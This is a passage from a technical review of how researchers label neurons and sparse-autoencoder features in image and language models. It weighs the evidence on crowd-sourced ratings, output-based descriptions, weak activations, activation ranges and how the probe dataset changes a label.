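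If all three raters say yes, the probability is 0.66. Using such probabilities instead of votes cuts the number of ratings needed by another factor of about three. Together, the two changes reduce the cost of a study of 1,000 pairs of units and labels from about $90,000 to $2,160.

The study covered 100 units from each of two ImageNet networks, with labels from five methods. Even the best method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. For a rare concept and a unit that is simply on or off, the correlation is approximately the square root of recall times precision, so 0.2 would fit a label with 20 per cent recall and 20 per cent precision, or one with 80 per cent recall and 5 per cent precision. This is only a rough guide because real activations vary in strength, and raters' remaining errors may also lower the figure. The correlation is still much lower than one would expect after seeing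 nine pictures of the same thing.

Linear Explanations, which chooses labels to fit the whole range of activations, was the best method. Two newer methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones. *Beyond Top Activations* attributes this partly to their focus on the strongest examples, which leads them to write labels that are too narrow. Scoring labels on top examples has the opposite problem, because it can't penalise labels that are too broad.

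Linear Explanations comes from the same research group as the study, and the version tested uses SigLIP to find its labels. SigLIP also helped to choose the images and interpret the ratings, which could have favoured the method. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), also interpreted the ratings without SigLIP's guesses. The method's average correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.18 on one network and from 0.24 to 0.15 on the other, but it still came first on both. Both versions of the study cover only late layers of networks trained on ImageNet, and ordinary crowd workers may not recognise concepts that require expertise.

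### Descriptions from a unit's effect on the output

Better ratings of inputs still wouldn't show how a unit affects the network's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) bases descriptions on that effect instead. In its example, a language model feature's top texts are about bidding and competition, but the feature makes the model more likely to produce the word "war". Together, the top texts and this effect suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war", which a label based on the top texts alone would miss.

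Vocabulary projection multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, which shows the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Token change sets the feature to a high value on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both methods, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, they generate one set of texts with the feature amplified and two more sets, each with a random feature amplified. Another model then picks the set that fits the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the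 percentage of descriptions that passed each test, for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and for neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Description based on | Gemma SAE, input | Gemma SAE, output | Llama SAE, input | Llama SAE, output | Llama neurons, input | Llama neurons, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 | 49.2 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 18.2 | 64.2 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
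| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 21.4 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| All three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |

For the Llama neurons, descriptions from top examples did well on the input test but hardly better than guessing on the output test. Huang and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4's explanations give little information about what a neuron does. For the Gemma features, combining all three sources improved both scores by several points.

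Output-based descriptions do not always have an advantage. On the Llama SAE features, top examples did as well on the output test as token change, and better than vocabulary projection. On the Llama neurons, vocabulary projection alone had a higher output score than the combination. The input scores are hard to compare between neurons and SAE features, because an SAE feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails the test, whereas a neuron nearly always has some activation to compare.

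Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 Gemma features and compared by hand the descriptions produced from top examples with those produced from vocabulary projection, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 per cent, the description from vocabulary projection was more general. For the remaining 13 per cent, the descriptions had no clear relation.

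Output-based descriptions can also help with features that no text in the probe dataset activates. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the tokens and descriptions from their two methods to write prompts for 1,850 such features. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the features from SAEs trained on the activations that pass between layers, but only 9 per cent of those from SAEs trained on feed-forward layers.

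Both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks something hard to express in words, such as a token's position in the text. Vocabulary projection also works poorly in early layers. The output test is noisy, and it measures only whether a description fits better than two random alternatives. "Conflict" might pass as easily as "war", so a high score does not rule out a label that is too broad.

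## What units respond to below their highest activations

Researchers usually choose a label from a unit's strongest activations and then apply it to the whole unit. This works only if weaker activations mean the same as strong ones. Suppose the images that activate a unit most strongly all show dogs, and another image activates it half as strongly. That image may show a weaker instance of the same concept, such as a wolf or a dog half hidden behind a fence. It may show a different concept that the unit also responds to, such as a bicycle. Or it may have nothing in common with the other images that activate the unit at that level, in which case the activation is noise for the purpose of labelling.

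If a unit labelled "dog" also responds weakly to other inputs, the label's accuracy depends on what those inputs are. Wolves are compatible with the label, and if wolves and foxes regularly produce activations halfway up the unit's range, the activation may even measure how dog-like an input is. If the inputs include bicycles, the label is incomplete and the unit is polysemantic. If the weak activations are noise, a researcher can keep the label but should apply it only above some activation level. Whether the researcher can ignore activations below that level depends on how much they affect the network's output.

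### How much of a channel's effect comes from its top images

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set one channel to zero, recorded how the network's predictions changed on the ImageNet validation images, restored the channel and moved on to the next. They define the impact of a channel on an image x as

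I(x) = (ΔAcc(x) − ΔL(x)) / 2

ΔAcc(x) is positive if the network classifies the image correctly only with the channel, negative if it does so only without it, and zero otherwise. ΔL(x) is the change in loss when the channel is removed. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct class. Oikarinen and Weng divide ΔAcc(x) by the number of images that the intact network classifies correctly, and ΔL(x) by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means that the channel helps.

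They then sorted the images by the channel's average activation, and calculated how much of the total impact comes from the top fraction β:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If all images mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the effect. The table gives averages over the channels in the first layer, the last block of layers, and the whole network. The last column divides each whole-network share by the corresponding share of images.

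| Images, ranked by activation | Number of images | First layer | Last block | All layers | Effect per image, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 1,000 | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 1.5 times |

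MILAN's 15 images therefore account for only 0.26 per cent of the effect, and CLIP-Dissect's 100 for only 1.5 per cent. An image in the top 15 has 8.6 times the effect of an average image, and one from the weaker half has less than half the average effect. But there are so few top images that the rest account for nearly all of the effect.

The other images don't necessarily carry nearly all of the channel's meaning, because the measure adds up absolute values and so counts harmful effects as much as helpful ones. Suppose a channel's weak activations are pure noise that raises the loss slightly on one image and lowers it by the same amount on another. The two effects cancel out in the network's overall performance, but both add to the total here. The table therefore shows that weak activations change the output, but they could do that even if they were noise.

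The ranking also causes a problem in the earlier layers. It uses the average of each activation map, so a photograph with one small, intense patch of activation can rank in the middle of the list. The table then counts the effect of a strong local activation as the effect of a weak one. This may partly explain why the effect looks so evenly spread in the first layer. It can't explain the figures for the channels at the end of the last block, because the network averages those maps before it classifies the image.

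### Snow at the top and dogs lower down

Oikarinen and Weng divided a channel's range of activations into eight equal steps, from zero to its maximum, and counted which ImageNet classes and broader categories appeared at each step. Channel 136 in the last block responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down. The two may be partly related, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds and people often photograph huskies in snow, but a label based on the strongest images, such as "skiing", would leave out the dogs.

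In the same block, channel 140 responds to birds at nearly every activation level, but the kind of bird varies with the level. The label "bird" therefore holds well below the highest activations, while a label naming the species in the top examples would not. Oikarinen and Weng chose these two channels as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common either pattern is.

As a remedy, Oikarinen and Weng describe each channel by a weighted sum of concepts, which predicts its activation on an image x:

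predicted activation = w₁ · P(c₁ | x) + w₂ · P(c₂ | x) + … + constant

P(c | x) is the probability that the image contains concept c, taken either from human labels or from SigLIP. The weights come from fitting the sum to the channel's activations on 70 per cent of the images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. A search then builds a short list from the concepts with the largest weights. It adds a concept only if this raises the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on a separate 10 per cent of the images, and it stops at ten concepts. For ResNet-50, descriptions average between four and five concepts.

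CLIP-Dissect labelled one of these channels "lobster". The weighted sum for it is 2.45 × decapod crustacean (the group that includes lobsters and crabs) + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. It predicts an activation of 2.92 for a photograph that certainly shows a lobster, 1.77 for one that certainly shows a flute, and 0.47 for one that shows neither. The single label left out the instruments. However, MILAN described the same channel as "human hands", and flute players' fingers are in view when they play. The channel may be responding to a shape that claws and fingers share. If so, the sum lists two kinds of image that contain the shape without identifying the shape itself.

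To compare the methods, Oikarinen and Weng gave each description to a different SigLIP model, which predicted the activations on the remaining 20 per cent of the images. The table shows the average correlation between the predicted and real activations for units in the second-to-last layer. Network Dissection and MILAN don't apply to ViT-B/16, an image transformer, because its units have no activation maps here.

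| Network | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Weighted sum, human labels | Weighted sum, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, scenes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | n/a | n/a | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Some of this gain could come from allowing more words. But on ViT-B/16 the weighted sums contain fewer than two concepts on average, and the correlation still doubles, so fitting the whole range seems to produce better concepts as well as longer lists. Using related models to write and test the descriptions also raises the score. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the testing model with one from the CLIP family, the score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30, though CLIP-Dissect still scored only 0.17.

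In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced the real activations in ResNet-50 with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the loss on each image. A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the prediction did no better than the channel's average activation. The weighted sums from SigLIP averaged 0.07, more than three times the 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect's labels, but both scores are very low. Oikarinen and Weng consider three explanations: the channels may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or the model that makes the predictions may be poor. They believe the first accounts for a large part of the shortfall.

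### Separate labels for bands of activation

La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five clusters, or bands, and labelled each band with the best three-concept formula they could find. Mu and Andreas had done the same for the top of the range. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the lowest band often received formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas came up for many units.

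Such a label could mean that the units detect colours. To test this, La Rosa and colleagues ran the algorithm on untrained networks, where it gave labels of this kind to every band. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are unrelated to any concept. The table shows how often default labels occurred in the trained ResNet-18. The last column gives the share of predictions that changed when the researchers masked the activations in a band.

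| Band | Average IoU of the label | Units with a default label | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |

The IoU is highest in the lowest activation band, where the labels are least meaningful, because that band and the three colours all cover large areas and overlap by chance. A researcher who compared bands by IoU alone would wrongly conclude that weak activations are the easiest to interpret.

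The noise lies near zero, which isn't always the bottom of the range. La Rosa and colleagues also studied a layer of DenseNet-161 whose activations can be negative. In that layer, 95 per cent of the units had a default label in the middle band, but only 5 per cent had one in the lowest band, and the same share in the highest. Strongly negative activations in these units evidently correspond to particular concepts, and a list of top-activating examples would miss those concepts.

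Above the noise, La Rosa and colleagues found some units whose labels are related across activation bands and others whose labels are not. Unit 455 of the ResNet-18 responds to streets in most bands, and the settings become more specific as the activation rises. They call this progressive specialisation, and describe a general tendency for weaker activations to go with broad concepts such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones with particular objects. Unit 368, by contrast, has labels as different as windmills, closets and amusement parks in different bands.

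They also observed that weaker activations tend to surround the object that causes the strongest ones. This may partly be an artefact of enlarging the activation maps. The maps in late layers are coarse, and enlarging them to the size of the photograph fills in intermediate values around every peak. A unit that responded only to windmills would therefore still appear to respond moderately to the sky around them.

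When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand, they judged about 85 per cent to be polysemantic over the whole range, compared with the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas had reported for the highest activations. The increase looks like strong evidence that units change their meaning lower down, but a unit now had five chances to fail. If each band had a 31 per cent chance of looking incoherent, independently of the others, the share of units with at least one such band would be

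1 − 0.69⁵ = 0.84

Bands of the same unit are unlikely to be independent, and La Rosa and colleagues call the judgement subjective. The remaining 15 per cent of units, whose labels were related in every band, may be the more informative part of the result.

Masking the lowest band of activations changed 9.7 per cent of predictions, although 93 per cent of the units had only a default label there. Later layers can evidently be sensitive to activations that no concept in the vocabulary describes, so this apparent noise may not be harmless. But the result doesn't show that later layers were extracting information from these activations, since removing many values from a layer may change some predictions whatever the values represented. Both this result and the ResNet-50 figures show an effect on the output, but neither shows what the activations mean.

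### Predicting less extreme images

The labelling method's vocabulary also limits what these experiments can find, because people might recognise a pattern in the weaker activations that the method has no word for. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this without using labels. They used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people study examples from both ends of a unit's activation range and then pick which of two new photographs activates the unit more strongly.

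Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time across nine networks when the two new photographs also came from the extremes. The researchers repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50, keeping the same example images but taking the new photographs from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of the unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at the lower two. When the examples were synthetic images, accuracy was already close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people predicted well at the extremes were not reliably the ones they predicted well at lower levels.

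Top examples help participants surprisingly little with photographs at the 99th percentile, even though these activate the unit more than 99 per cent of ImageNet does. This result is less damaging to the labels than it looks, because most concepts are rare. Each ImageNet class makes up only about 0.1 per cent of the images, so if a unit detected one class perfectly, all the photographs of that class would rank above the 99th percentile. A participant who understood the unit completely would then find nothing of the class in either test photograph. The two photographs also differ less in activation, which makes the test harder. The test shows that top examples give little information about the rest of the unit's activation range, but not whether that range contains another concept or noise.

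Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated the objection that a unit might behave differently at different activation levels. They found that the distribution of activations had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so they expected the unit to behave similarly throughout. This is only weak support, because several overlapping humps, each from a different concept, can add up to one smooth hump.

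### Assigning concepts to ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, report overlapping humps of this kind in language models. They plotted each neuron's activations separately for texts in different labelled categories, such as news articles on world affairs, sport, business and technology. The plots were close to bell curves, often with different centres. For one neuron in Llama 3.2 3B that they associate with technology, articles near the centre of the technology curve were about microchips and processors, while those near its upper edge were about subscription plans and the Tokyo stock exchange.

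They therefore assign a concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. The range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the neuron's average activation for that concept. If a neuron's activation on business articles averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, its range for business is 0.5 to 1.5.

To test these ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one category of text, such as one of DBPedia's 14 types of encyclopedia article, without harming its performance on the others. They selected the neurons in the layer with the highest activations for that category (the top 50 per cent in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama). They then set these neurons to zero, either always or only when a neuron's activation fell within the range.

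| Model and dataset | Target category, whole neurons | Target category, ranges only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. Removing only the range lowered accuracy on the target category almost as much as setting whole neurons to zero, and lowered it less on the other categories. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. For the news categories, perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose from 7.0 to 8.0 when only the range was removed and to 12.8 when whole neurons were set to zero.

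For the target category, though, the two interventions are nearly the same by design, because the range covers about 99 per cent of a bell curve. The interesting comparison is on the other categories, where deleting only a range removes fewer activations and so should do less damage in any case. A fairer comparison would delete an equal number of activations chosen at random. The ranges also overlap heavily. If two categories have equally wide curves with centres two standard deviations apart, 69 per cent of one category's activations fall within the other's range. This may be why Llama still lost 48 points on the other news categories.

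A neuron's activations for different topics can centre on different levels even if it tracks a single concept. For example, a neuron that tracked how technical a text is would activate at different levels for articles on processors, company results and marathons, because they are technical to different degrees. Dividing its range into a technology section and a business section would misdescribe it.

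### Weak activations as interference

People who label units from their top examples can reply that a weak activation contributes little and may be only interference. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. Suppose the directions for dogs and bicycles have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If an input activates the bicycle feature with strength 10, it also has an activation of 1 along the dog direction, even though nothing in it resembles a dog. On this view, the label "dog" describes what the unit represents, and the weak activation on bicycles is a side effect that later layers may be able to ignore.

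The ResNet-50 figures support one part of this defence, since images in the weaker half of the range each have less than half the average effect. But together, the 90 per cent of images outside the top tenth account for 69 per cent of the total effect. If those activations are interference, that interference still affects the later layers. We can't tell from these figures whether they are interference, because the measure counts helpful and harmful effects alike. Adding up the signed effects at each activation level would be more informative, because the effects of pure interference should largely cancel out.

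These figures don't carry over directly to SAE features. A ResNet-50 channel usually has some activation on every image, so removing it changes something nearly everywhere, whereas a sparse feature is exactly zero on nearly all text, where removing it has no effect. For a sparse feature, the useful comparison is between strong and weak non-zero activations. Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on 100 tokens and 0.5 on another 900. If its effect is proportional to its activation, the strong activations contribute 800 and the weak ones 450, so the weak ones make up 90 per cent of the active tokens but only 36 per cent of the effect. The real proportions will vary between features, and a feature with many weak activations could still get most of its effect from them.

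*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known analysis of an SAE feature by activation level, for an Arabic script feature in a small language model. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of the model's training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98 per cent above an activation of 5 and falls to 25 per cent where the feature is barely active, so the label is wrong for three quarters of the weakest activations. But Arabic is still about 190 times as common among them as in the training text, which suggests that they are a mixture of the labelled concept and something else.

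In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate from 0 to 3 how well passages fitted the labels of a few features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Passages with strong activations nearly always received the top rating, and the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The researchers had picked these features because they looked clear, so the ratings for a typical feature may well fall sooner.

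Labels also depend on which part of a feature's activation range the examples come from. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top-activating excerpts with labels written from excerpts across the whole range. As with image channels, the labels from top excerpts were more specific but captured less of the feature's weaker activity.

Haider and colleagues repeated their deletion test on SAE features. As with neurons, deleting only a category's range of activations damaged that category about as much as deleting the whole feature, and did less damage to other categories and to the model's general predictions. The same reservations apply here, but the result suggests that a feature can activate at different strengths for different categories, even when it comes from a method designed to give each concept its own unit.

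### Curve detectors

Some labels remain accurate well below a unit's highest activations. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a family of units in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Each unit seemed to respond to curved lines at a particular orientation. The researchers sampled photographs from across the range of activation and sorted them by hand. Strong activations came from curves at the expected orientation. Weaker ones often came from imperfect curves, as one would expect if the same concept were present to a lesser degree. Photographs without a matching curve turned up mainly among the weak activations.

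They also drew artificial curves and varied the radius and orientation. As a curve turned away from a unit's preferred orientation, that unit's activation fell and the activation of another unit in the family rose. This test shows directly what the intermediate activations correspond to, without the ambiguity of photographs, in which a curve may always come with a wheel or a dog's ear. It works because a curve is simple to draw and can be turned by a known amount, such as ten degrees, whereas there is no comparable way to change how doglike a photograph is by a known amount.

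## How the probe dataset and the list of concepts change the label

If we remove the spaniel and the terrier from the six photographs in the first example, the channel's two strongest examples become a football pitch and a golf course. The channel hasn't changed, but someone who saw only those two photographs would label it "sports ground" or "grass" instead of "dog". A unit's top-activating examples are the inputs in the dataset that activate it most, so they depend on the dataset as well as the unit.

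A unit's top-activating example is the strongest only among the inputs tested, and other inputs can activate the unit far more. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) took 924 neurons of BERT and found the word in its vocabulary that activated each one most. They then optimised an artificial input for each neuron. The average activation was 1.3 for the best words and 42.5 for the artificial inputs, so the words reached only about 3 per cent of the artificial inputs' activation. They infer that the best word doesn't capture what a neuron encodes. But the artificial inputs don't resemble any word, and a label for a language model's neuron normally has to cover only real text.

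### One neuron in several collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron's top examples suggest the same label in different datasets. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and they used the marker's 768 last-layer activations as a summary of the sentence, so each neuron had one activation per sentence. The table describes the strongest examples they give for neuron 221.

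| Collection | Sentences | Strongest examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events introduced by a date |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | None given |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone with only the Quora questions would have labelled the neuron "song titles", and could not have told from those ten sentences that the label fails on other datasets.

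To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a randomly chosen neuron, the ten that most activated a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. A pattern could be any property that at least three sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Two people judged each set.

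| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average sentences that fit the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Top-activating sentences usually share a pattern, far more often than random sentences do, but the pattern depends on the collection the sentences come from. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections, after merging patterns with the same meaning. Random directions did as well as neurons, which matters for the choice of baseline.

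### Why the patterns change

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each collection occupies its own region of activation space. When they plotted the sentences in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, the four collections formed separate clusters, and a linear classifier could easily separate most of them. The sentences furthest along a given direction in one cluster therefore need not resemble those furthest along it in another.

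They also compared the top ten activations between pairs of collections, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, all top ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Merging such a pair would produce a top ten from just one collection, hiding the other's pattern. Pooling data is therefore not enough to reveal that a label depends on the dataset. A researcher has to look at each collection separately, or look below the highest activations, where the second pattern would still be.

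Separate regions explain only why the patterns differ. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the patterns arise because BERT places similar sentences close together. If one question about a song happens to lie far out along a direction, its neighbours will often lie far out too, and many of them will be about songs. The top ten can then share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with that topic.

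To test this, they measured how similar the top ten sentences were to one another and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two distributions averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one (p = 0.0004). The difference supports the explanation, although it was not significant at the 5 per cent level in either Wikipedia collection. Both values are also close to zero on a scale where 1 means identical distributions, so it is unclear how much of the effect local similarity explains.

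The patterns persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others, and when they left out the furthest 10 per cent. This suggests that the patterns did not depend on a few unusual sentences, although such sentences often appeared among the top examples. One Quora question about a rap lyric was among the top examples of 56 neurons, and the furthest 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places.

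The remaining cause is that people see patterns too readily. The six annotators found an average of between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per set, although they didn't all judge the same sets. Annotators also disagreed about 38 per cent of the random sets. But this tendency can explain only a small part of the result, because both annotators found a pattern in 14 per cent of the random sets, compared with 80 per cent of the sets from neurons.

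### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A direction can still have a stable meaning that its top examples fail to show. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- With a global concept, sentences about mathematics become more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts.
- With a dataset-level concept, this is true only in the region that one dataset occupies.
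- With a local concept, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

Someone who labels a unit implicitly claims that it represents a global concept, or at least one that holds wherever people will use the label. The top examples from one dataset could come from any of the three kinds of concept.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted words instead of reading sentences. They sorted each collection's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. They tested every neuron against 915 words and symbols that were frequent in all four collections. Within a single collection, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9 per cent did so in all four.

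The reported chance rate is 1.7 per cent, because five groups can come in 120 orders and only two of these rise or fall steadily. This rate applies to a single collection, so its closeness to 1.9 per cent does not show that the result is due to chance. If the counts were in random order, about one pair in 13 million would pass in all four collections.

A stricter comparison uses the rates in each collection to calculate how many pairs would rise in all four or fall in all four if the collections' trends were unrelated. The expected figure is about 0.06 per cent, but the actual figure was 1.6 per cent, about 25 times as high. So some directions do track the same words in all the collections. The quotation mark has the most neurons with such consistent trends, followed mostly by ordinary words like "can", "is" and "was". The directions may therefore reflect grammar or style more than subject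 matter. A steady trend in how often a word occurs is also much weaker than a label such as "detects questions".

The study is small. The numbers for the separate collections add up to 25 sets for neurons, so 25 seems to be the number of sets, not the number of neurons examined in all four collections. This leaves it unclear how many neurons the average of 2.5 patterns is based on. The study covers only one model, and mainly its last layer, with an informal look at two earlier ones. Each activation summarises a whole sentence, whereas most labels for language models describe activations on single tokens. The result shows that a convincing label can depend entirely on the dataset, but the figure of 2.5 may not apply to other models or other kinds of unit.

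### Changing the photographs

The same thing happens with overlap labels for image networks. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used Network Dissection twice to label the neurons in a late layer of a scene-trained ResNet-18, first with 19,733 photographs from ADE20k and then with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden. The table shows six of the 123 neurons that passed the IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both datasets.

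| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.08 | potted plant | 0.19 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.07 | bus | 0.20 |
| 435 | runway | 0.07 | airplane | 0.19 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.07 | horse | 0.17 |
| 257 | tent | 0.04 | bus | 0.28 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.19 | TV | 0.09 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count pairs like the first three as the same or similar, and pairs like the last three as very different. The number of neurons with very different labels is 60 in the main text and 69 in the appendix, about half in either case. The count excludes neurons that passed the cut-off with only one of the collections, although their labels are no more stable.

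A difference in how common a concept is can produce such changes, even if the unit behaves identically in both datasets. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal photographs but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. Suppose a unit is active on half of all photographs with a dog and on 5 per cent of the others:

| | Pascal | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a dog | 12% | 0.5% |
| Precision of "dog" (share of dog photographs that activate the unit) | 50% | 50% |
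| Recall of "dog" (share of activating photographs with a dog) | 58% | 5% |
| IoU with "dog" | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The precision stays the same because it depends only on the dog photographs. The recall and the IoU fall sharply because most of the ADE20k photographs that activate the unit show something other than a dog. Another concept could then easily have a higher IoU than "dog".

This also weakens Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument about polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses could receive a different label from each dataset, and both labels would be partly right. They reject this explanation of the differing labels for most of the neurons because only 7 of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both concepts. But a neuron could respond to horses and still have a low IoU with them in a dataset where horses are rare.

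The experiment changes both the photographs and their annotations, since each collection has its own. The labels "autobus" and "bus" differ only in name. To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to annotate both sets of photographs with the same list of concepts.

Another of their tests comes closer to this. It starts from a concept and looks for the direction in a layer that best separates photographs with the concept from photographs without it. They did this for 32 concepts that each appear in more than 1 per cent of the photographs. The directions separated the photographs well, but the two directions for the same concept, one from each collection, had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. The list of concepts can't explain this difference, because the concept's name was the same in both cases. But many different directions in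 a layer with hundreds of neurons can separate the same photographs, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the concept means something different in each collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, which suits someone who wants to know what a unit does on ordinary inputs. Someone who plans to use the label on unfamiliar inputs also needs to test on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend.

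Even a second sample from the same source could change a label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this effect can be. If a researcher scores m concepts by accuracy on n random images, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within

√(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

of its true value. The concept with the highest score is then at most twice this distance below the best one on the list. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and a probability of 95 per cent, the distance is 0.023.

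For IoU, n counts only the images that activate the unit or contain the concept. If there are 500 of these for each concept, the distance rises to 0.10, and the chosen label's IoU could be 0.2 below that of the best label. Typical IoUs are around 0.05, so the guarantee would be useless. Real errors are usually smaller than this worst case.

Yan and colleagues therefore also measured stability directly. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original images, with repeats allowed, and relabelled neurons of a ResNet-50 on each one. Network Dissection's labels changed less than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering". But resampling one collection doesn't test how the labels would change with a different collection. For example, neuron 221 might look like a song-title neuron in every resample of the Quora questions.

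### When the right concept is not on the list

The dataset also determines which concepts on a list a researcher can tell apart. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a search for neurons that detect politicians. If the dataset consists of politicians' names and random words, very few of the random words will refer to other people. A neuron that responds to any person would then look like a politician neuron, even if "person" is also on the list.

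A concept missing from the list can't become a label, whichever probe dataset is used. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score poorly if it matches a concept that Broden doesn't contain. They also attribute the low share of good labels in AlexNet's first layer to the limited choice of colours and textures. A unit without a label may therefore match a describable concept that isn't on the list.

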